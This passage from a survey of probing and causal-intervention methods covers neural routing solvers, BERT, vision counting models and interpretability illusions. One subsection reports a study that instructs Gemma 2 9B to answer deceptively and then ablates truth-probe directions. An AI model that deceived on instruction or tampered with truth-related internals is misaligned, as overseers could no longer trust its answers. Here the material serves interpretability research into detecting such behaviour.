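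The removal experiment is weaker evidence that the model ignores constraint violations altogether. The probe directions for repetitions in rows, columns and boxes had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the probes seem to have found a general sign of conflict instead of three separate ones. But probes trained for the same target with different random seeds had a similarity of only about 0.71. Removing one of these directions would leave about half the squared length of another, so the model might still be able to detect the conflict from what remained. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether the information was gone.

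## Neural networks trained to solve routing problems

Neural routing solvers are small networks that take the coordinates of a set of cities and output a route, without reading any text. They are useful to compare with language models because they are trained to produce short routes, so researchers can test whether a problem's structure is easier to decode from networks that find better routes.

In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied three transformers, AM, POMO and LEHD, mainly on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. All three networks build the route one city at a time and represent each city with a hidden state of 128 numbers. AM computes these states with three layers and POMO with six, both only once, before the route begins. LEHD computes initial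 states with one layer, then uses six more layers at every step to recompute the states of the remaining cities, when the current city is already known.

### The distance between two cities

The first probe predicted the straight-line distance between the current city and a randomly chosen unvisited one. Its input was the hidden states of the two cities, joined together. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues added product terms, which multiply the two states coordinate by coordinate. These are the R² values for problems with 20 cities:

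| Hidden states | States only | States and products |
|---|---|---|
| AM, before the first layer | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| AM, last layer | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| POMO, last layer | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| LEHD, last layer | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Before the first layer, the hidden state is only a linear function of the city's coordinates, so a linear probe cannot recover the distance between two cities. For example, if two cities lie on a line, each at position 0 or 1, their distance is the XOR of the positions (1 if they differ, 0 otherwise), which is not a linear function of them. For cities in a square, the probe's R² is 0 by symmetry. Mirroring the map along either axis preserves distances but reverses each city's offset from the centre along that axis, so distance is uncorrelated with every coordinate.

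Products solve the problem on the line exactly, because the distance between positions $a$ and $b$ is $a + b - 2ab$. In a square, they help because two cities in the same half of the map tend to be closer together, and the product of their offsets from the centre is positive. For two random points in a square, the best linear combination of coordinates and products has an R² of 0.71, the same as the measured value.

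The 0.71 is therefore the floor for probes with products, because it requires nothing from the network. The ceiling is 1, since the coordinates determine the distance. On this scale, AM recovers 75% of the headroom, POMO 28% and LEHD 80%. Even a high score needs little computation. If a layer only added the squares of each city's coordinates to its hidden state, a probe with products could assemble the squared distance:

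$$(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2 = x_i^2 + x_j^2 - 2x_ix_j + y_i^2 + y_j^2 - 2y_iy_j$$

For random points, the squared distance alone accounts for 93% of the variance in distance.

The low scores of AM and POMO without products don't show that these networks lack information about distance. As with other pairs of items, the linear probe only adds up one score per city, so the best it can do is to use how central each city is. Cities near a corner are farther from the others on average. For two random points, such a sum reaches an R² of at most about 0.23. AM and POMO scored 0.22 and 0.20 on problems with 100 cities, so they were already close to this limit. (AM's 0.25 with 20 cities is slightly above it, perhaps because each state also reflects where the other cities are.)

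LEHD can exceed the limit because attention can add the distance from the current city to each candidate's hidden state. The R² for this distance was 0.999 after the first of the six repeated layers. For the distance between two unvisited cities, it was only 0.26 at that layer and 0.09 at the last. The large gap between LEHD and the other two networks therefore comes mostly from when they compute their hidden states. Probing an untrained LEHD would help show how much training contributes.

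### Avoiding the nearest city

A greedy solver always goes to the nearest unvisited city, which often leads to long detours later. For their second target, Zhang and colleagues looked for points where the greedy choice differs from the best route. In one example, the current city is 4, the nearest is 5 and the best route goes to 3. The pair (4, 3) then becomes a positive example and the pair (4, 5) a negative one. They used an exact solver to confirm each label, by checking that forcing the greedy connection or forbidding the optimal one made the route longer. These are the probes' AUCs:

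| Hidden states | 20 cities | 20, with products | 100 cities | 100, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM, before the first layer | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AM, last layer | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| POMO, last layer | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| LEHD, last layer | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

This is better evidence of computation than the distance result, because a probe on the input has an AUC close to 0.5 even with the products that account for 71% of the variance in distance. The scores for the two targets also move in opposite directions with depth. From POMO's first layer to its last, with products and 20 cities, the R² for distance fell from 0.95 to 0.79 while the AUC for the optimal edge rose from 0.74 to 0.86. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in DIFUSCO, a solver of a different design, where the R² fell from 0.95 to 0.87 and the AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.73.

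However, 0.5 is too low a baseline, because a classifier that received only the distance between the two cities had an AUC of 0.64, according to the paper's appendix. The main text describes this result as close to 0.5.

The choice of examples creates a larger problem. Every negative example is the nearest available city, and every positive example is farther away. A probe could therefore classify all of them correctly by detecting whether the candidate is the nearest, without any information about the best route. The candidate's distance alone would not reveal this, because 0.1 may be the shortest distance in one problem but not in another. But attention lets a network compare the candidates within a problem, so its hidden states could encode which one is nearest. Adding cases in which the nearest city is the right choice would remove this shortcut.

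### Vehicle capacity

Zhang and colleagues also probed solvers for a delivery problem in which each customer has a demand and each vehicle has a limited capacity. One probe predicted the sum of two customers' demands. Demand is one of the three input numbers for each customer, so the R² was 1 before the first layer. At the last layer, with 100 customers, it had fallen to 0.96 for AM, 0.87 for POMO and 0.94 for LEHD.

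When the probe received only the products, POMO's score dropped to 0.13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such networks may no longer recognize when a demand exceeds the capacity, and may depend on the program that blocks forbidden moves. The evidence is weak, because the same states still gave 0.87 without the products. A solver also needs to compare one customer's demand with the remaining capacity, which is different from adding two demands.

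Another probe predicted whether two customers share a vehicle in a near-optimal solution. With 100 customers and products, the AUC rose from 0.58 at the input, close to the chance level of 0.5, to 0.93 in AM, 0.80 in POMO and 0.86 in LEHD.

### Probe scores and route quality

Zhang and colleagues point out that the ranking of the three networks by optimal-edge AUC matches their ranking by route quality. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, measured the quality of all three under the same conditions, letting each network build a single route for each problem. The table combines their results for 100 cities with the probe scores, which include products:

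| Network | Extra length over the best route | Optimal-edge AUC | Distance R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 4.35% | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| POMO | 0.85% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| LEHD | 0.57% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The three networks rank in the same order by AUC as by route quality, but not by distance score, since the weakest solver has the highest R². With only three networks, a matching order is weak evidence, because a random order would match one time in six. The orders do not match on the delivery problem, where AM had the best score for shared vehicles but was not the best solver.

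The AUC also stayed at 0.80 when the quality of POMO's solutions dropped sharply. Its extra length rose from 0.85% to 4.22% when the network, trained on 100 cities, was given problems with 200.

### Reading individual coefficients

A linear probe on two hidden states has 256 coefficients, and Zhang and colleagues examined which of them were large and statistically different from zero. They call this Coefficient Significance Probing. They took networks trained on 20 cities, fitted one probe on 20-city problems and another on 100-city problems, and compared the five largest coefficients. This is how many of the five were the same:

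| Target | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimal edge | 1 | 0 | 2 |

LEHD's two largest coefficients were for the same coordinates at both sizes, 31 and 69 when predicting distance and 31 and 97 when predicting the optimal edge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks generalize well when they keep encoding a feature in the same coordinates. In support, they found that AM and POMO reused more coordinates when the problems grew only from 20 to 21 cities. But for distance, POMO kept as many of its top five coordinates as LEHD did at 100 cities, although POMO generalizes much less well.

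Coefficients are also hard to interpret when coordinates are correlated. If two coordinates always have the same value, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give identical predictions, so the data cannot show which coordinate matters. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each coefficient is about three times as large as it would be without it, so an informative coordinate can appear insignificant. A coordinate can also receive a large weight only because it cancels interference in another one. Zhang and colleagues found few strong correlations between coordinates, and the exceptions they mention were in LEHD. A table of pairwise correlations would not reveal that a coordinate is a combination of several others.

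They tested the coefficients more directly by changing LEHD's last hidden state on problems with 100 cities:

| Change to the last hidden state | Extra length over the best route |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57% |
| Keep only 31 and 97 | 0.65% |
| Keep only 32 and 97 | 0.75% |
| Keep only 21 and 123 | 183.80% |
| Set 31 to zero | 0.90% |
| Set 97 to zero | 1.80% |
| Set both to zero | 60.43% |

Two of the 128 coordinates are therefore almost enough to choose the next city. The table also shows that a large coefficient does not make a coordinate irreplaceable. Removing coordinate 31 alone did little harm, and coordinate 32 could replace it with little loss, even though 32 was not among the top five for either target.

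The experiment changed only the final hidden states, which LEHD converts into one score per candidate with a linear map. It shows which coordinates this map depends on, but the earlier layers may need many more coordinates to compute the values of these.

Based on this result, Zhang and colleagues added a training penalty that encourages LEHD to use fewer coordinates in its last hidden state. They trained it on 100-city problems at four penalty strengths. On 1,000-city problems, the extra length fell from 3.17% to between 2.87% and 3.05%. On a standard collection of benchmark problems, the three weaker penalties reduced it from 5.26% to about 5%, but the strongest raised it to 8.61%. The gains are small, and without repeated training runs it is hard to know how much of them is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

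### Cities several steps ahead

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (Narad, Boussioux and Wagner, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder instead of probing for features chosen in advance, and found directions that respond to cities on the outer boundary or in dense clusters. Askari and colleagues describe this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues as correlational, although setting coordinates to zero is an intervention.

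Their own probes scored every unvisited city to predict which one the network would choose several steps later. For the next city, accuracy was almost perfect in all three networks, as expected so close to the output. For the city after that, it was about 80% in LEHD and much lower in AM and POMO. LEHD's advantage lasted for four to five steps.

Askari and colleagues then tested whether LEHD uses this information. They found the cities LEHD would visit two to five steps ahead if it took its second choice for the next city. Pushing those cities' hidden states along the probe directions moved LEHD's preference towards the second choice. Pushes of the same size in random directions had little effect. This is better evidence of planning than the optimal-edge probe provides, because they edited only the hidden states of cities that would come later in the route and left those of the two competing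 cities unchanged.

### Removing a city or closing a road

A study from February 2026 probed an AM-style solver for the effects of changing a 100-city problem. One target was the city whose removal would shorten the best route the most. The other was the connection on the best route that would add the most length if it were forbidden. An exact solver provided the labels by solving each changed problem again. The table shows how often each method identified the right city or connection:

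| Method | City to remove | Connection to forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Simple geometric rule | 44% | 54% |
| Transformer trained on geometric features | 58% | 14% |
| Linear probe, untrained solver | 16% | 13% |
| Linear probe, trained solver | 41% | 41% |
| Transformer probe, untrained solver | 50% | 22% |
| Transformer probe, trained solver | 62% | 46% |

The rule for cities selects the city farthest from its nearest neighbour, and the rule for connections selects the connection with the longest detour through a third city.

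Training the solver clearly helped the linear probes, but neither of them beat the simple rule. The transformer probe did better, but it scored 50% even on the untrained solver, which shows that it is flexible enough to compute much of the answer itself. Combining its scores with those of the transformer trained on geometric features raised accuracy for cities to 65%, from 58% with the geometric features alone. As in conditional probing, this suggests that the hidden states add information beyond the geometric features. With 250 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

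For connections, a rule that repairs the known best route was right 67% of the time, and adding the probe raised this to 73%. That test had only 100 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study also compared saved versions of the solver from different stages of training, at three model sizes. This tests the link between probe scores and route quality better than comparing AM, POMO and LEHD, because the basic design stays the same. Across all versions, the rank correlation between route quality and the linear probe's accuracy was 0.90 for cities and 0.69 for connections. However, route quality and probe accuracy can both rise with training time and model size without one causing the other. Within the smallest model, the correlation for connections was −0.45, because the probe's accuracy rose early and then fell slightly while the routes kept improving.

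## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A decodable feature may be only a by-product of the model's processing. For example, a model may encode the 100 nodes and 1902 edges listed in a graph's header even if the question is only about node 7. A feature may also be correlated with something the model does use. If every graph has 100 nodes, a probe can decode density from a model that relies only on the number of edges. An intervention is needed to test whether the model uses the feature itself.

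### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy demonstrated the problem early on in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs.

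In one type of recurrent network, probes for tense were right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, against 50% for guessing. Probes for whether the subject was singular or plural were similarly accurate after both, at 78.8% and 79.5%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors started from random values, accuracy for tense fell to about 63% but was still similar for both kinds of training.

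Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Probe accuracy was lower for networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that hidden states retain irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

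### Three ways to edit a hidden state

The interventions on Othello and Sudoku models used versions of three basic edits. Let $w$ be the probe direction and $h$ the hidden state, so that $w \cdot h$ is the probe's reading, leaving out any constant. The first edit removes the direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

The second, called steering, adds a multiple of it, with $\alpha$ setting the strength:

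$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The third, called patching, copies the reading from the hidden state $h_s$ of another instance, the source:

$$h' = h + \frac{w\cdot h_s - w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

For example, take $w = (1, 1)$, $h = (3, 1)$ and $h_s = (0, 2)$:

| Edit | New state | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Remove the direction | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Add it once ($\alpha = 1$) | (4, 2) | 6 |
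| Copy the reading from the source | (2, 0) | 2 |

The difference between the two coordinates is 2 in every row, because none of the edits changes the state in the perpendicular direction.

Removal tests whether the model needs the information, and steering tests whether the output moves in the expected direction. Patching is more specific because it sets the feature to a value the model computed for a real instance. Removal sets the reading to 0 for every instance, but 0 is neutral only if the researcher has first subtracted the average state. Otherwise, 0 could correspond to an extreme density.

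### Amnesic probing

Removing one direction often isn't enough, because a new probe may find the same feature in another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a linear classifier for a grammatical property, removed its directions from BERT's hidden states and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT's output layer still predicted the right word. Before the removal, it had done so 94% of the time.

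Any removal destroys some information, so they also removed the same number of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, probe directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
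| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that a high probe score does not mean that a later part of the network uses the information, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4.

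The random comparison shows that damage increases with the number of directions removed, so the large drop for grammatical relations is not evidence that they matter most. Removing them takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, which leaves little information of any kind. The evidence that the model uses the feature is much stronger for the 45 part-of-speech tags, where removing random directions instead left accuracy 44 points higher.

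Elazar and colleagues added a second control for correlated information. They gave the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations must have destroyed other information too. Retraining could explain part of the recovery, so this control is less conclusive than it looks.

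### Counting objects in images

Patching can show that a model doesn't use information a probe can read, or that it uses information the probe can't read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports both mismatches in a 12-layer transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The transformer had a token for each image patch and a summary token for the whole image.

In one experiment, researchers removed one of the two objects in an image to make a second image. The remaining object looked the same in both, but copying its token's hidden state from the two-object image into the one-object image at a middle layer changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes decoded the count poorly from object tokens in the middle layers. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the object tokens' hidden states no longer affected the answer.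 Probes could also decode the count from the summary token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token's hidden state changed the answer only in the final layers.

Part of this pattern follows from the network's design. After the last layer, an object token cannot affect the answer because no attention remains to carry its information to the summary token. The middle-layer result is more surprising, but the probes had only about 750 training images for states of 768 numbers, so more data might have made the count easier to decode. Huang and Chang also copied whole hidden states rather than just a probe direction, so the effect shows that the object tokens mattered, but not that a stored count was responsible. In one test, copying an object's state from an image with four objects into an image with one changed the answer only to 2.

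### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B with an AUC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively, and it responded "True" or "False" to each statement. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe the hidden state with 16,384 learned directions, then ranked these directions in two ways: by how closely they aligned with the probe direction, and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

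They then removed groups of directions. Removing 16 directions that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random groups changed 1%. Removing the probe-only directions changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did, but it changed fewer answers.

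The gap was smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the directions using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared group changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only group changed 8.5%. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1%, so that direction clearly mattered. Removing another set of 16 directions, chosen for how much they contributed to the probe's readings, changed 17.6%. The result is therefore mainly a reason not to judge a direction's importance by its alignment with the probe, and it doesn't show that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

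How the answers change also matters. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared directions changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Before the edit, the model had answered "True" to 89% of the statements, so an edit that only made "False" more likely had many answers to change. The experiment shows that these directions influence the answer, but not that the model uses them to judge truth.

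### When removal damages something else

The two-dimensional example also shows how removal can mislead. Suppose a model's answer depends only on whether the second coordinate is positive, and a researcher wants to test a feature encoded by the first. Removing $w = (1, 1)$ turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which changes the answer even though the model never used the first coordinate.

A probe may learn such a slanted direction even when the first coordinate would be enough. Suppose the feature is present in the states (1, 1) and (3, −1) and absent in (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, and the nearest state is 1 from the boundary. The direction (1, 1) also separates them perfectly, and the nearest state is 1.41 from the boundary. Training that favours a wide gap will therefore produce the slanted direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers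 are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this happens whenever other features also separate the cases closest to the boundary.

They tested the consequences on classifiers that they had trained not to use a certain property, by keeping it constant in the training data. Repeatedly removing information about that property should not have lowered these classifiers' accuracy. But in a task about contradictions between sentences, removing information about negation words eventually reduced a classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation was correlated with the answer in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

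Kumar and colleagues recommend first trying a removal method on a model known not to use the feature. As another safeguard, a researcher who generates the problems can choose instances in which the tested feature is uncorrelated with the others. This is not a complete solution, because in one of Kumar and colleagues' artificial datasets, enough rounds of removal destroyed the classifier even without a correlation. Measuring the other features before and after the removal would show whether it had damaged them.

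### Edits that are too large, or have no effect

A large edit can produce a state that no real input would, and the model's response may then reveal little about its normal computation. For instance, if steering raises a density probe's reading to 1.7, no graph has that density. The edited reading should stay within the range for real instances, and the output should change gradually as $\alpha$ increases. Random edits of the same size show how much the output changes from disturbance alone. Because a model may be insensitive to most random directions, a stricter comparison uses the probe direction for a feature that is irrelevant to the question.

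Tiwari and colleagues also found that removing the shared directions took away 5.7% of the hidden state's length on average, and that every answer was still either "True" or "False". The second result rules out a complete breakdown, but a model answering arbitrarily could also give only those two answers.

A model may use a feature even when editing it has no effect. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy of the information, or another route through the network, may preserve the behaviour. For example, if a researcher removes the number of nodes from the last token after layer 10, attention in layer 11 may retrieve it from the header again. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) also notes, citing earlier work, that some components become active only when others fail. Researchers can therefore edit every relevant token and, as in the Othello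 experiments, repeat the edit in later layers. They can also train a new probe on the later layers to check whether the feature has returned.

### Effects through an idle path

An edit can even produce the expected answer in a way the model normally does not. Suppose that switching from one instance to another changes the hidden state by (1, 0), but the output equals the second coordinate. Copying the whole state from one instance to the other then has no effect on the output. But copying only the component along (1, 1) changes the state by (0.5, 0.5), so the output changes by 0.5. This edit changes the second coordinate, which is normally the same for both instances.

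Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, using unfinished sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person, whose name the model must supply. They trained a direction inside one MLP so that copying the activity along it would make the model behave as if the first two names were in the opposite order. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas copying the MLP's entire activity slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

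Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute that this counts as an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing every such edit with one that copies the whole state at the same place. If copying the part has a larger effect than copying the whole, the rest of the state must normally counteract the part. They found this often with directions trained to change the output as much as possible. Probe directions should have this problem less often, because they are not trained to affect the output.

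The comparison does not catch every case. Makelov and colleagues describe a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is $x$ again. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0) from input 3 into input 1 gives the state (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3, the same output as copying the whole state. But the edit works by changing the second number, which is always 0 in normal runs. So it is also worth checking whether the part of the state that produces the effect varies between real instances.

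### A new answer that is known in advance

Structured problems make a better test possible, because a program can compute what the answer should become. Suppose a model has to find A in each of these problems without writing out any steps:

- Original: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. Here B is 5 and the answer is 6.
- Source: A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 5. Here B is 7 and the answer is 9.

The researcher takes the component that a probe reads as B in the source and copies it into the original. If the model uses this value to calculate A, it should now answer 1 + 7 = 8. If it still answers 6, the edit had no effect on the answer, perhaps because the model has another copy of B. An answer of 9 would suggest that the edit carried over the source's answer instead of B. Any other number would suggest that the edit only disrupted the calculation.

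The source problem must have a different first number because, if both problems began with A = 1 + B, the source's answer would also be 8, and the test could not distinguish copying B from copying the answer. The model must also solve both problems correctly without an edit, and the edit should not change its answer to a question that does not depend on B.

Merely changing the old answer is a much weaker result. Of the earlier experiments, the Othello edits came closest to the stronger standard, because the rules determine the legal moves on each edited board.

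The same design works for some features of graphs. Suppose the question is how many more neighbours the best-connected node has than node 1. In the original graph, the maximum degree is 50 and node 1 has degree 38, so the answer is 12. In the source graph, the degrees are 55 and 40, so the answer is 15. Copying only the maximum degree from the source should change the original answer to 17. Both graphs can have 100 nodes and 1,902 edges, so a difference in node or edge count can't explain the change.

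Density does not allow such a clean test, because two graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges have the same density. The source therefore has to differ from the original in at least one of those numbers. If copying the density reading changes the answer, the model may be using either the density or a number that changed with it.
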